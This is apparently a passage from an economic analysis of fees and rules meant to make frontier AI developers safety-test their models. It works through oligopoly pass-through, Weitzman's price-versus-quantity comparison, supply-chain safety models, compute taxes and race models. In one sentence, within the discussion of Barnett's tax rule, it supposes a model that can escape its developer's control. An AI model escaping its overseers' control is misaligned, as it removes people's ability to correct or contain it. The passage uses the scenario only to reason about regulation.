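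The usual answer to the Lucas critique is a structural model, like the one of US air polluters. Such a model is based on firms' aims and costs, which should change less than their habits when a policy changes. For five AI developers, it would also have to include how each company responds to the others.

The conditions hold much better for the developers' customers. A great many businesses buy access to frontier models, most of them too small to affect the price, and developers change their prices fairly often. An elasticity estimated from those changes could help predict how much use would fall if a fee raised prices, but not which developers would test.

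### What averaging does with five firms

Suppose each firm independently holds back a release with probability 0.6. The expected share that holds back is 60% regardless of the number of firms. The actual share varies around that figure with a standard deviation, a measure of its typical distance from the average, of

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ N)

where p is the probability and N the number of firms.

| Number of firms | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Chance that the share is within 5 points of 60% |
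|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 35% |
| 50 | 6.9 | 53% |
| 500 | 2.2 | 98% |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | Almost 100% |

If each firm independently has a 60% chance of holding back, a forecast that 60% of 5,000 firms will do so will be very nearly right. With only five firms, the most likely result is that three hold back, but that happens just 35% of the time, and two or fewer hold back 32% of the time.

Having many firms helps only if they decide independently. If the choices of any two firms had a correlation of 0.3, perhaps because all the firms watched the same market leader, the standard deviation would be 27 points with 5,000 firms and 32 with five.

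The average can also be the wrong target. Suppose all five developers have the market leader's costs and s is $25 million, so that a $145 million fee makes each of them 90% likely to test. If they decide independently, there is only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five test. This would hardly matter for carbon dioxide, because the damage depends on total emissions and one factory adds little to them. But if a single untested model could cause a catastrophe, the regulator needs all five to test. Each developer must be about 99% likely to test for a 95% chance that all five do, which in this example takes a fee of roughly $205 million.

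If the companies' choices are positively correlated, all five are more likely to test, although the average is harder to predict. If they always made the same choice, all five would test 90% of the time and none would test the other 10%.

### Large firms and mean-field games

Companies also differ in size, which weakens averaging further. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, studied this for whole economies. If every firm's output varies independently with the same standard deviation σ, measured in percent, the standard deviation of total output is

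σ × √(s₁² + s₂² + … )

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the firms' shares of the total. With N equal firms, this becomes σ ÷ √N. A million equal firms that each varied by 12% a year would move national output by only 0.012%.

Real firms vary greatly in size. They roughly follow Zipf's law, so the second-largest is about half the size of the largest and the third-largest about a third. Gabaix showed that volatility then falls in proportion to 1 ÷ ln N instead of 1 ÷ √N, where N is the number of firms. For a million firms, √N is 1,000 and ln N is only about 14. He found that shocks specific to the 100 largest US firms appear to explain about a third of the variation in US output growth. Arata (2020), in *The role of granularity in the variance and tail probability*, traced both the variance and the chance of extreme outcomes to the size of the largest firm.

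Suppose five developers account for 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of all use of frontier models, and each independently has a 60% chance of testing. The share of use that comes from tested models then has a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, compared with 22 for five developers of equal size. Correctly predicting what the largest developer will do improves a forecast of that share more than correctly predicting what the three smallest will do. However, a model's share of use is a poor guide to its danger, and a small developer could have the riskiest model. A regulator that can rank the models by expected harm should weight them by that instead of by use.

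Mean-field game theory, which mathematicians developed in the 2000s, models firms as strategic but has each one respond to the average behavior of a very large number of firms instead of to individual rivals. A solution is an average that results when every firm responds to it. With infinitely many firms, no single firm can change the average. With a finite number, a firm could do a little better by paying attention to particular rivals, so the solution is only approximate. In many standard versions, the upper limit on that gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of firms, so it is about 32 times as large with five firms as with 5,000.

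If one of five developers starts testing, the share that tests rises by 20 percentage points, and the other four may change their plans. The mean-field approximation leaves out that response. Some versions include one dominant firm alongside many small ones, which might suit a leading developer and the businesses that build on its products.

### Choosing between a price and a limit

If a regulator can't predict what companies will do about a fee, it could order them all to test instead. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), compared these approaches. A price leaves the company to choose how much safety to provide, and a quantity rule fixes the amount whatever it costs. If the regulator knew all the costs and benefits, it could get the same result either way. If it is unsure about costs, the expected advantage of the price is

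Δ = σ² ÷ (2 × C''²) × (B'' + C'')

C'' is the rate at which the marginal cost of safety rises as a company provides more of it. B'' is the rate at which the marginal benefit changes, and is negative because each additional unit of safety is worth less than the last. σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost. A price is better if Δ is positive, which happens when the marginal cost curve is steeper than the marginal benefit curve.

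*Price vs Quantity* (Bourany, 2023), a set of lecture slides, summarises the derivation, which treats both curves as straight lines near the best quantity. A company whose marginal cost is α higher than expected reduces its safety work by α ÷ C''. So σ² ÷ C''² is the variance of the company's response to the price, and Δ is half that variance multiplied by the difference between the slopes. A less predictable response therefore makes the choice of instrument more important, but the slopes determine which instrument is better.

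Suppose the marginal cost of testing rises by $4 million with each extra week, and the regulator's estimate of it is typically wrong by $8 million. Under a fee, the length of testing has a standard deviation of two weeks. If the marginal benefit falls by $2 million with each extra week, the fee does better than a fixed testing period by an average of $4 million. If the marginal benefit falls by $10 million with each extra week, the fixed period does better by an average of $12 million. Doubling the regulator's error quadruples both of these advantages.

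In a footnote, Weitzman gives the extreme example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Too few would be a disaster, and any extra would be useless. Offering a price per flight would attract the cheapest suppliers, but nobody could be sure how many planes would come. He thinks it is undoubtedly better to order the flights, even if some cost more than necessary. Getting all five developers to test a dangerous kind of model is a similar problem. A fee looks better for harms that build up gradually, such as pollution from data centres.

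The formula assumes that errors about cost are unrelated to errors about benefit, which may be false for frontier AI. The company with the most capable model could lose the most from delay and also pose the greatest danger. If so, it would be the least likely to test under a flat fee, which is another reason to prefer a requirement.

A requirement works only if the regulator can block the release or impose a sanction larger than the company's gain from disobeying; otherwise the requirement is in effect another price.

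Several governments may also regulate the same companies. In *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) analysed jurisdictions that respond to one another's pollution policies. He found that the same comparison of slopes should guide each of them, provided that their uncertainties are independent. The strategic players in that model are governments, so the result doesn't show that the rule holds when companies act strategically.

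### Models in which firms copy success

Evolutionary game theory offers a way to model rivalry without assuming that anyone calculates a best response. Firms try strategies and copy the ones that seem to work. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, applied this to a population of 100 developers that race each other in pairs. A developer that skips safety precautions works faster by a factor s, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses what it gained. From time to time, one developer compares itself with another and copies its strategy with probability

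1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

where β is the strength of the pull towards success. Very occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random. The model gives the proportion of time that the population spends in each strategy over the long run.

In a short race for a large prize, developers would earn more if all were safe than if all were unsafe, if the risk p is above 1 − 1 ÷ s. But imitating one another leads them to safety only if p is above 1 − 1 ÷ (3s). If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between the two thresholds, imitation leads developers to skip precautions even though they would all be better off safe, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation only in that range. When five developers race at once, the upper threshold rises to 94%, because a single unsafe developer is enough to beat the safe ones.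 Han and colleagues count only the developers' payoffs as welfare, so a public that shared the harm might also want regulation at lower risks.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, simulated 50 AI companies and 50 private regulators that a government pays to inspect them. Under one scheme, a regulator earned a bounty for each unsafe company it caught. This failed because companies behaved safely whenever a regulator had invested in good tests, so the regulator had nobody to catch. Regulators stopped investing, and the companies went back to behaving unsafely. Another scheme paid every regulator unless it missed unsafe behaviour that it should have caught. Many regulators kept investing, and unsafe behaviour became less common but did not disappear.

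*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) simulates 100 developers and 100 users. If users never check what they are buying, a developer has a reason to be safe only when the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety, as in the comparison of C with p × F. Checking by users can partly replace the penalty. In a version with infinitely many developers and users, developers became safe even though the penalty was a fifth of the cost of safety, as long as checking cost little. When checking cost more, safety rose and fell in cycles, and at the highest checking cost it collapsed.

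Some of these models cannot describe five companies. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) tracks the share of AI enterprises that provide truthful information and lets that share vary continuously between 0% and 100%, so it can take values such as 30%, which would be one and a half companies out of five.

It is also doubtful that large AI developers imitate in this way. They do copy each other's products, and several have published similar safety frameworks, but they also employ people to work out what a rival will do next. Bova and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that large companies may look further ahead and imitate less, though they defend imitation as a useful first approximation. The assumption affects some of their model's results. Under the bounty scheme, regulators that reasoned ahead would abandon good tests, as imitators do. Under the other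 scheme, they would all invest where good tests could deter unsafe companies, whereas some imitators do not.

The difference is larger if the five racers in Han and colleagues' model are the whole population. Suppose they compete for a $100 billion prize, with a 95% chance of a setback for anyone who skips precautions. If all five take precautions, each wins $20 billion on average. If one skips them, it will finish first but have only a 5% chance of keeping the prize. That chance is worth $7.5 billion after the model's adjustment for finishing sooner. A company that thinks ahead will therefore take precautions if it expects the others to.

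Developers that imitate more successful rivals would not stay safe. If one of five skipped precautions, it would expect $7.5 billion while its four safe rivals expected almost nothing, so they would copy it until all five were unsafe and expected $1.5 billion each. In a population of 100, imitation leads to safety at this level of risk because developers in unsafe races can see others doing better in safe ones, but five companies in a single race have no other race to learn from.

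Learning by imitation also takes many rounds. A leading developer releases only a few major AI models a year, and the regulator wants to prevent a catastrophe that might happen before companies have time to learn. Models of imitation predict long-run proportions but not when they will be reached, so a regulator can't use them to predict what five companies will do when a fee takes effect next January.

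## How a fee changes output and prices among a few competitors

The standard model of a few firms that think ahead dates from 1838, when the French mathematician Augustin Cournot imagined two owners of mineral springs who each decide how much water to sell, knowing that extra sales will lower the price for both. For AI developers, the quantity is how much use of its AI models each one sells, so Cournot's model covers competition for sales but not for a technical lead.

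### When every developer pays

Suppose N developers sell interchangeable services. If they sell Q units of use between them, customers will pay a price per unit of

P = a − b × Q

where a is the price at which nobody would buy, and b is how far the price falls with each extra unit. Each unit costs c to supply and carries a fee of t. If a developer's rivals sell R units in total, its best response is to sell

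q = (a − c − t − b × R) ÷ (2 × b)

In a Nash equilibrium, every developer does this at once. If they all have the same costs, R is N − 1 times q, and the solution is

q = (a − c − t) ÷ (b × (N + 1))

P = (a + N × (c + t)) ÷ (N + 1)

Each extra dollar of fee therefore raises the price by N ÷ (N + 1) dollars. This fraction is the pass-through, the share of the fee that customers pay through a higher price.

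In an example with invented figures, four developers sell in a market where the price starts at $30 and falls by $1 for every billion units they sell in total. Running costs are $5 a unit. Without a fee, each developer sells 5 billion units a year at $10 and earns $25 billion after running costs. With a fee of $1 a unit, each sells 4.8 billion units at $10.80, so customers pay 80 cents of the fee through the higher price. Each developer pays $4.8 billion in fees, but its profit falls by only about $2 billion.

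The 80% figure depends on demand being a straight line. If demand had the constant elasticity of −2 used earlier, four developers would raise the price by $1.14 for every dollar of fee, and would earn more on each unit than before the fee. A forecaster would struggle to tell from past sales which curve is right, because both can fit well near the current price.

Nobody seems to have measured pass-through for frontier AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage tax on tokens, the fragments of text that developers bill for, to replace revenue that governments may lose to automation. They list pass-through and customers' sensitivity to prices among the unanswered questions. They also warn that companies could avoid the tax by running open models on their own hardware. This would limit pass-through. If an equally good open model cost customers $10.50 a unit to run, the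 four developers could raise their price by no more than 50 cents, whatever the fee.

### When only one developer pays

A fee may apply to only one developer, perhaps because no other has released an untested model or because its rivals are below a revenue threshold. In Cournot's model, the developer that pays the fee sells less, which raises the price, and its rivals respond by selling more.

With four developers, the one that pays the fee cuts its output by 0.8 × t ÷ b. Each of the other three adds 0.2 × t ÷ b, for a total of 0.6 × t ÷ b, which offsets three quarters of the cut. In the example, a $1 fee on one developer reduces its sales from 5 billion units to 4.2 billion, while each of the others increases its sales from 5 billion to 5.2 billion. Total use falls by only 0.2 billion units, and the price rises by 20 cents.

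| Number of developers | Pass-through if all pay | Share of one developer's cut that rivals replace if it alone pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | None |
| 2 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 75% |
| 5 | 83% | 80% |
| 10 | 91% | 90% |

Rivals replace less of a firm's output cut if their products differ from that firm's. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a version of Cournot's model in which a number between 0 and 1 measures how easily customers can substitute one product for another. With four firms and a value of 0.5, the formula implies that rivals replace half of the cut instead of three quarters.

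The replacement can raise or lower total harm, depending on how dangerous the rivals' models are. Suppose harm is proportional to use, and the developer that pays the fee causes $4 of expected harm per unit. Its cut of 0.8 billion units avoids $3.2 billion of harm. If its rivals' models cause $1 of harm per unit, their extra 0.6 billion units add only $0.6 billion, and the fee has moved customers to safer products. If the rivals' models cause $6 of harm per unit, the extra units add $3.6 billion, and total harm rises. With these changes in output, the fee increases total harm if the rivals' models cause over a third more harm per unit than the paying developer's.

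A fee on only one developer also reduces that developer's profit by much more than the fee itself. In this example, the developer pays $4.2 billion in fees, but its profit falls by $7.4 billion, while each rival gains $2 billion. Developers are therefore likely to lobby hard over which of them a fee covers.

### If developers compete on price

In Cournot's model firms choose quantities, but AI developers publish prices. In 1883 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand pointed out that this difference can change the outcome. If products are identical and costs are equal, firms undercut each other until the price equals the cost. A fee on all four developers then raises the price by the full amount of the fee. If the fee applies to only one developer, that developer loses all its customers to the other three, which serve them at the old price, so total use does not change and the regulator collects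 nothing.

Real models differ enough that a developer can charge slightly more than its rivals and keep most of its customers. Suppose two developers each sell 10 billion units at $10, with running costs of $5 a unit. A developer that raises its price by $1 loses 2 billion units of sales, and 1 billion of those go to its rival. If only one developer has to pay a fee of $1 a unit, it raises its price by 53 cents and its rival raises its own by 13 cents. The rival still gains customers, and its extra sales replace 29% of those the first developer loses. If the developers chose quantities instead of prices, the rival would replace 25%.

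Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer named these two kinds of response in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985). Actions are strategic substitutes if a firm's best response to a rival doing more is to do less, as with quantities in Cournot's model, and strategic complements if its best response is to do more. Prices are usually complements, because a firm can raise its price more safely when its rival has done the same.

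Safety testing could be a complement or a substitute. The market leader in the earlier examples loses less by testing if its rivals stop to test too. Testing is therefore a complement for that company, and a fee that makes its rivals test also makes it more likely to test. But a smaller developer might have its best chance to win customers while the leader is off the market. Delaying its own release to test would then hurt it more than usual, so testing would be a substitute, and a fee that made the leader test could lead the smaller company to skip its own tests. A regulator could look for evidence of both effects in how rivals responded the last time a leading developer postponed a release.

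The best model may also depend on how far ahead we are forecasting. Kreps and Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms which first build capacity and then compete on price can end up with Cournot's quantities and prices. AI developers fit this description fairly well, since they need data centres that take years to build. Suppose that the $5 cost of a unit includes $2 for building data centres, and that the four developers have capacity for exactly 20 billion units when the $1 fee arrives. The data centres are already paid for, so each sale now costs a developer only $3 plus the fee. At that cost, no developer would gain by selling less at a higher price while its rivals sell all they can. They therefore keep selling 20 billion units at $10 and at first absorb the whole fee. The price rises towards $10.80 only as they build less new capacity than they would have without the fee. Because capacity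 takes time to build, rivals also cannot immediately replace the sales of a developer that pays a fee alone, unless they have spare computing power or can rent some from it.

### Flat charges, entry and exit

A developer that owes a fee of $5 billion a year however much it sells has no reason to change its price or output. The fee lowers its profit by the same amount at every level of sales, so the most profitable level stays the same. Tsoy likewise contrasts per-token access fees, which reduce a business's use of a model, with subscriptions, which do not.

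But a large enough flat charge can drive a company out. Suppose one of the four developers spends $22 billion a year on research and training, leaving $3 billion of its $25 billion. If it expects no improvement, it will leave the market rather than pay a flat charge of $5 billion a year. The three that remain each sell 6.25 billion units, and the price rises from $10 to $11.25. A charge of up to $3 billion therefore doesn't affect customers, but one just above $3 billion raises the price by more than a $1 fee on every unit would.

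The surviving developers may not mind the charge, because each now earns $39 billion after running costs instead of $25 billion, and that gain exceeds the $5 billion charge. A flat charge also discourages newcomers. A fifth developer joining the original four would earn about $17 billion after running costs. With the charge, it would stay out if research and training cost more than $12 billion.

The regulator's $100 million charge for releasing an untested model is also flat, since it doesn't depend on how many people use the model. A developer that has decided to release will set the same price whether or not it owes the charge. The charge can affect whether a developer tests or releases a model, but it is unlikely to reduce use of a model already on sale.

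### Market power and the best rate

The economist James Buchanan objected to taxing firms with market power at the full marginal harm in *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969). A monopolist already restricts its output to keep the price up, so a tax that restricts output further may hurt customers more than it helps the people who suffer the harm.

In the example with four developers, suppose each unit of use does $10 of harm. The best total output is 15 billion units, where the price just covers the $5 running cost and the harm. Without a tax, the developers sell 20 billion. A tax of $10 a unit reduces sales to 12 billion, which is too few, and a tax of $6.25 gives exactly 15 billion. If the harm is only $3 a unit, the best output is 22 billion. The developers already sell less than that without a tax, so any tax makes matters worse.

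Barnett worked out the best rate in *The Pigouvian Tax Rule under Monopoly* (1980). When the harm per unit of output is fixed, it is

t = D − P ÷ |ε|

where D is the marginal harm, P the price and |ε| the elasticity of demand without its minus sign. The deduction is the amount by which the monopolist's price exceeds its marginal cost, including the tax. For N identical Cournot firms, the deduction is N times smaller. At the best output in the $10 example, the price is $15 and the elasticity is −1, so the deduction for four developers is $15 ÷ 4, or $3.75.

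Barnett also considered firms that can reduce harm without selling less. The deduction is then smaller, because less output is lost for each unit of harm avoided. Testing an AI model can likewise remove much of the expected harm without reducing sales much after release. Buchanan's objection therefore applies fully to a charge on use, but much less to a charge that falls as a developer tests more.

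The rule does not apply directly to a catastrophe whose probability depends little on sales. A model that can escape its developer's control may be about as dangerous with a thousand customers as with a million. A fee on each use would raise the price of the service but barely reduce the danger, unless the developer abandoned the model. A fee on release suits this kind of harm better, and it doesn't restrict output once the model is on sale.

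The best charge on release may exceed the harm. In *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986), Mankiw and Whinston showed that too many firms can enter a concentrated market, because a newcomer counts the customers it takes from rivals as a gain. When the fourth developer in the example enters, it earns $25 billion after running costs, its rivals lose $42 billion and customers gain $24 billion. The combined gain is only $7 billion before counting the newcomer's research costs. Suppose its model also carries $10 billion of expected harm. The public would be better off without the release, but a developer that had already paid for its research would still release the model, pay a $10 billion charge and keep $15 billion. To make its decision match the public interest, the charge would have to exceed the harm by $18 billion.

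For a model with no rivals, the correction lowers the charge instead of raising it. A lone developer with the same demand and running costs would earn $156 billion, and its customers would gain another $78 billion that it couldn't collect. A charge equal to the full harm could stop a release that was worth making, so the best charge is $78 billion below the harm. Regulators would therefore need to know whether a release mainly serves new uses or mainly takes business from existing models. For a catastrophic risk, though, the error in the estimate of harm could easily exceed either correction.

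### Carbon pricing in the US cement industry

The best evidence on how these effects combine comes from the cement industry, which only partly resembles frontier AI. Cement is heavy and expensive to move by land, so a few plants serve each region. New plants are costly, and imports compete mainly near the coast. *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2016) examines how a price on carbon dioxide would affect this industry.

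Fowlie and colleagues used more than two decades of data on US cement prices, sales, plants and capacity to build a structural model. Within each region, firms compete as in Cournot's model, but no firm can produce more than its capacity. Firms also decide over time whether to enter, expand, shrink or close, based partly on what they expect rivals to do. The researchers estimated demand, production costs, the supply of imports, and the costs of investing and closing. They then solved the model again with a carbon price, which the industry as a whole had never paid.

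The carbon price cut emissions, but it also led firms with market power, which were already selling too little cement, to sell even less. Over the longer run, some capacity closed, leaving customers with fewer local suppliers. In regions open to trade, foreign producers that paid no carbon price replaced part of the lost output, and their emissions offset part of the domestic reduction, an effect economists call leakage. Taking these effects together, Fowlie and colleagues found that charging firms for the full damage from their emissions made society worse off.

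Two other designs did better and could produce a net benefit, because they dealt directly with market power or leakage. One returned some of the money to firms in proportion to their output, so they still gained by emitting less per tonne but had less reason to cut production. The other also charged imports for their emissions.

These results are simulated, and simulations of concentrated markets have a mixed record. The cement example also probably exaggerates the problem for AI. More than half the carbon dioxide from making cement comes from the limestone itself, so a plant has limited ways to emit less without producing less. An AI developer has more room to reduce risk without selling less.

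The concept of leakage applies better to AI. If a US safety fee leads customers to move to a foreign developer or run an open model themselves, some of the risk moves with them. As with carbon dioxide, the country that sets the fee may suffer the harm wherever it starts.

Refunds would be harder to use with so few companies, because each would get back a large share of what it pays. Suppose the regulator charges developers according to risk and returns all the money in proportion to sales. With four equal developers, each gets back 25 cents of every extra dollar it pays, so its incentive to reduce risk is a quarter weaker. A developer with 40% of sales gets back 40 cents. The regulator could offset this with a higher rate, but a single rate would still give the largest developer the weakest incentive.

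### Who does the safety work in a supply chain

Many people use frontier models through another company's product, so a fee on developers can reach users in two steps. If four developers pass on 80% of a fee, and the four companies selling a product built on their models pass on 80% of that increase, the final price rises by 64 cents for each dollar of the fee. The companies selling the product also decide how much safety work to do themselves, and rules aimed at them can change how much the developers do.

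*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how weak regulation can backfire. In its analysis, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model with some level of safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of a company that builds a clinical notes application on someone else's model. Customers pay more for safer products, and the developer and the specialist split the revenue in shares they agreed on before starting work. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

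In the simplest numerical case, the companies have agreed to split revenue equally. Without regulation, the general developer brings safety to 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.50, and each earns a profit of 0.19. A regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, with a penalty so high that nobody would choose to pay it. The product already exceeds this requirement, but the general developer can now do no safety work and still be sure that the specialist will bring safety to 0.49. Safety therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.49. The general developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist's falls to 0.005, which is just enough to keep it in business.

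Without the rule, the general developer would lose by doing this, because the specialist would stop at 0.25 and revenue would halve. With this split, a minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to the minimum. A minimum of 0.38 would therefore cut safety by almost a quarter. Minimums above 0.50 raise safety, until the product is no longer worth selling. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule on the specialist lowers safety in this way.

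They also find that if the regulator requires 0.5 from the general developer and 1 from the specialist, safety doubles and both companies earn 0.25, more than they did without rules. Both already wanted to do more, but neither could rely on the other to do its part.

In a theoretical model where several competing businesses use one general developer's AI system, Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard for the businesses does not backfire. The businesses lose money from accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. Both they and the developer can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training. The standard either changes nothing or raises the total amount of safety training, and it never leads the developer to do less.

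Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. Competition seems to explain little of the difference. In the approximation that Tsoy solves, competition affects how much safety training each business wants, but no business's choice depends on what its rivals spend on safety. Two other assumptions explain more of the difference.

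One difference between the models is how the business or specialist responds when the general developer cuts back on safety. In Tsoy's model, extra safety training always costs the same per example, so each business has a fixed safety target and makes up any shortfall. The general developer can already count on this without regulation, so a required minimum below the target gives it no new opportunity to cut back. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever level it starts from. Any cut by the general developer therefore makes the final product less safe, until the rule requires the specialist to make up the difference.

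The two models also differ in when the companies agree on payment. Laufer and colleagues fix the revenue shares beforehand, so a general developer that does less safety work keeps its share. In Tsoy's model, the general developer invests first and negotiates its access fee afterwards, and a business that has to do more of the safety work will pay less for access.

In Laufer and colleagues' example, changing only the payment stops the backfiring. Suppose that, after the general developer has done its safety work, the specialist agrees to pay it a flat sum equal to half of what the specialist expects to earn from the product. Without a rule, the general developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.75. A safety minimum just below 0.75 changes nothing, because if the general developer did less, the two companies would have less to divide. A minimum of 0.9 leads the general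 developer to raise its own contribution to 0.3.

Most sales of frontier models look closer to the arrangement Tsoy describes. Developers set prices after they have trained a model, and a business that finds one model too expensive to make safe can often switch to another. Long-term revenue-sharing agreements are closer to what Laufer and colleagues describe, so a forecaster should find out how the companies pay each other before predicting which of them will do the safety work.

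Bargaining can also undo a regulator's choice of who pays. Tsoy finds that if a government moves part of an existing liability from the businesses to the general developer, access fees rise to compensate, and safety and profits stay the same. Additional liability usually raises safety, but it can lower safety if much of the cost would remain however safe the model is, because a less profitable product justifies less investment.

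Even when nothing backfires, the general developer in Tsoy's model may do too little safety work. That work benefits every business that uses its AI model, but the developer collects only part of the benefit when it negotiates with each business separately. The businesses might be willing to pay for more if they could bargain together. A subsidy for this work, or a minimum standard for the developer's AI model, could correct the problem, though too strict a standard could drive the developer from the market.

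These results apply to everyday failures that customers notice. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk, and Laufer and colleagues assume that customers pay for safety. A hospital will pay more for clinical notes with fewer mistakes, but probably very little extra for a lower chance that the underlying model helps a stranger make a weapon. The company that sells the notes application would also have difficulty testing for that danger. A rule that only requires that company to make its own product safe would give the general developer little reason to reduce the larger risk.

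## How a fee works when developers race to be first

Developers compete for a technical lead as well as for sales, and the lead may be worth far more to them than a year's revenue. Economists model this rivalry as a contest, in which each firm's chance of winning a prize depends on its effort or speed relative to its rivals. In a contest, a developer that spends three weeks on safety testing loses some of its chance of winning as well as sales. Models of AI races are theoretical so far, and their results differ on whether the danger of a catastrophe would make developers slow down without a fee.

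### A tax on computing power

A government can count chips more easily than it can measure risk, so a tax on computing power would be one of the simplest fees to collect. But safety research also needs computing power, so the tax would make that research more expensive. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) worked out when a higher price for computing power would make AI safer overall.

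In their model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. If it spends Xₚ units on performance and Xₛ on safety, it gets

p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

where p is performance, s is safety, and A and B are constants. β is the percentage by which performance rises when a developer spends 1% more computing power on it, and α is the same for safety. θ describes how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable: a 1% rise in performance lowers safety by θ percent. The number s gives the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a developer with s = 9 has a 90% chance of not causing one. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and a disaster hurts all of them.

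Putting the first equation into the second gives

s = (A ÷ B^θ) × Xₛ^α × Xₚ^(−θβ)

Suppose a higher price leads every developer to halve both kinds of spending. Safety is then multiplied by ½^(α − θβ). This is above 1 only if α − θβ is negative, so the price rise makes AI safer only if

θ > α ÷ β

If α and β are both 0.5, quadrupling the computing power spent on performance doubles performance, and quadrupling the computing power spent on safety doubles safety at a given level of performance. The condition becomes θ > 1. If θ is 2, a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster raises that chance to 93% by halving its spending, because a less capable system is easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to 88%, because the loss of safety research matters more. If θ is 1, the chance stays at 90%.

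Developers don't have to cut both kinds of spending equally, so Jensen and colleagues computed the Nash equilibrium for a wide range of values. The same condition held each time. They call this a robust observation because they did not prove it.

Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier AI, so a regulator can't be sure that a tax on computing power would reduce risk. A tax only on the computing power used for performance would be safer, because in these equations, with α and β at 0.5, it reduces risk whenever θ is positive. But developers would have a reason to relabel capability research as safety research. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the two are hard to tell apart, and that genuine safety research can also advance capabilities.

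Jensen and colleagues also looked at charging developers different prices. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster as unlikely as the regulator wants, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend its cheap computing power on safety. This result assumes that a developer benefits from better performance only through a higher chance of winning. A small subsidy can increase the risk, since the developer that gets it may spend more on performance while its rival neglects safety to keep up.

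Which developer to help depends on θ. In one set of simulations, one developer was twice as good as the other at turning computing power into performance, and a subsidy halved the price for whoever received it. When θ was fairly high, helping the stronger developer was safer than helping the weaker one, because a bigger lead eased some of the pressure on it. When θ was higher still, helping neither was best. When θ was low and either developer could cause a disaster, helping the weaker one was safer, because it would otherwise have fallen further behind and cut corners on safety.

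Subsidising the more cautious developer was not reliably safer. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise a developer that thinks safety is hard than one that thinks it is far easier. But if the developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less worried one. The more worried developer, unlike the less worried one, will not give up much safety to keep up with a subsidised rival. Exempting a careful company from a fee would be a subsidy of this kind, and might make its rivals more reckless.

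### A fee on the first to deploy

A tax on computing power raises everyone's costs. A fee can also fall only on the company that deploys a dangerous system first, and Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a reason to prefer that. In Tan's model, two rivals are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work humans can. V is the value of the system, which changes unpredictably over time, and deploying it costs I. With probability π the system is safe. The leader, which deploys first, then gets a share 1 − S of the value, and the follower gets S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

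Leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

A developer tries to go first as soon as leading pays better than following. The catastrophe costs the leader and the follower the same amount, so it drops out of the comparison, and each tries to go first once V passes

I ÷ ((1 − 2S) × π)

Tan calls this the preemption threshold. Suppose that, in billions of dollars, I is 100 and D is 1,000, while S is 0.2 and π is 0.5. The threshold is then $333 billion. At that value the leader and the follower each expect to lose $467 billion. Deployment pays for the leader in its own right only when V is above

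(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ ((1 − S) × π)

which is $1,500 billion here. Tan calls this the survival threshold, and the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If the system is worth $1,000 billion, for example, the leader expects to lose $200 billion and the follower $400 billion. Each would rather lead than follow, although both would do better if neither deployed. Making the catastrophe ten times worse raises the survival threshold to $12,750 billion, but leaves the preemption threshold at $333 billion.

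Now add a fee φ that only the first deployer owes. It appears in the leader's payoff and not in the follower's, so it does not drop out. The preemption threshold becomes

(I + φ) ÷ ((1 − 2S) × π)

A fee of $350 billion raises the system value at which developers deploy from $333 billion to $1,500 billion, which closes the gap. If the system is worth $1,000 billion, a developer facing the fee expects to lose $550 billion by leading and $400 billion by following, so both developers wait. If the value doubled every year and nothing else changed, the fee would delay deployment by a little over two years.

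The survival threshold of $1,500 billion leaves out the fee, which is a transfer to the government, and counts only the leader's own loss from a catastrophe. If the follower's loss is also counted, deployment is worthwhile only above $2,200 billion, and the fee has to be $560 billion. Including harm to the public would raise the fee further.

The fee works only if a developer can avoid it by waiting. If the first deployment led the government to impose an equal levy on every developer, the levy would cancel out when a developer compared deploying first with waiting, just as the catastrophe does.

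Tan proposes a deposit that the leader must post before deploying. In Tan's equations, the leader loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe. With a 50% chance of that, a $700 billion deposit would have the same effect as a $350 billion fee. But in the paper's text, the leader would also lose the deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. This second penalty is much closer to the regulator's charge for releasing an untested model, and a developer could avoid it by getting the certificate.

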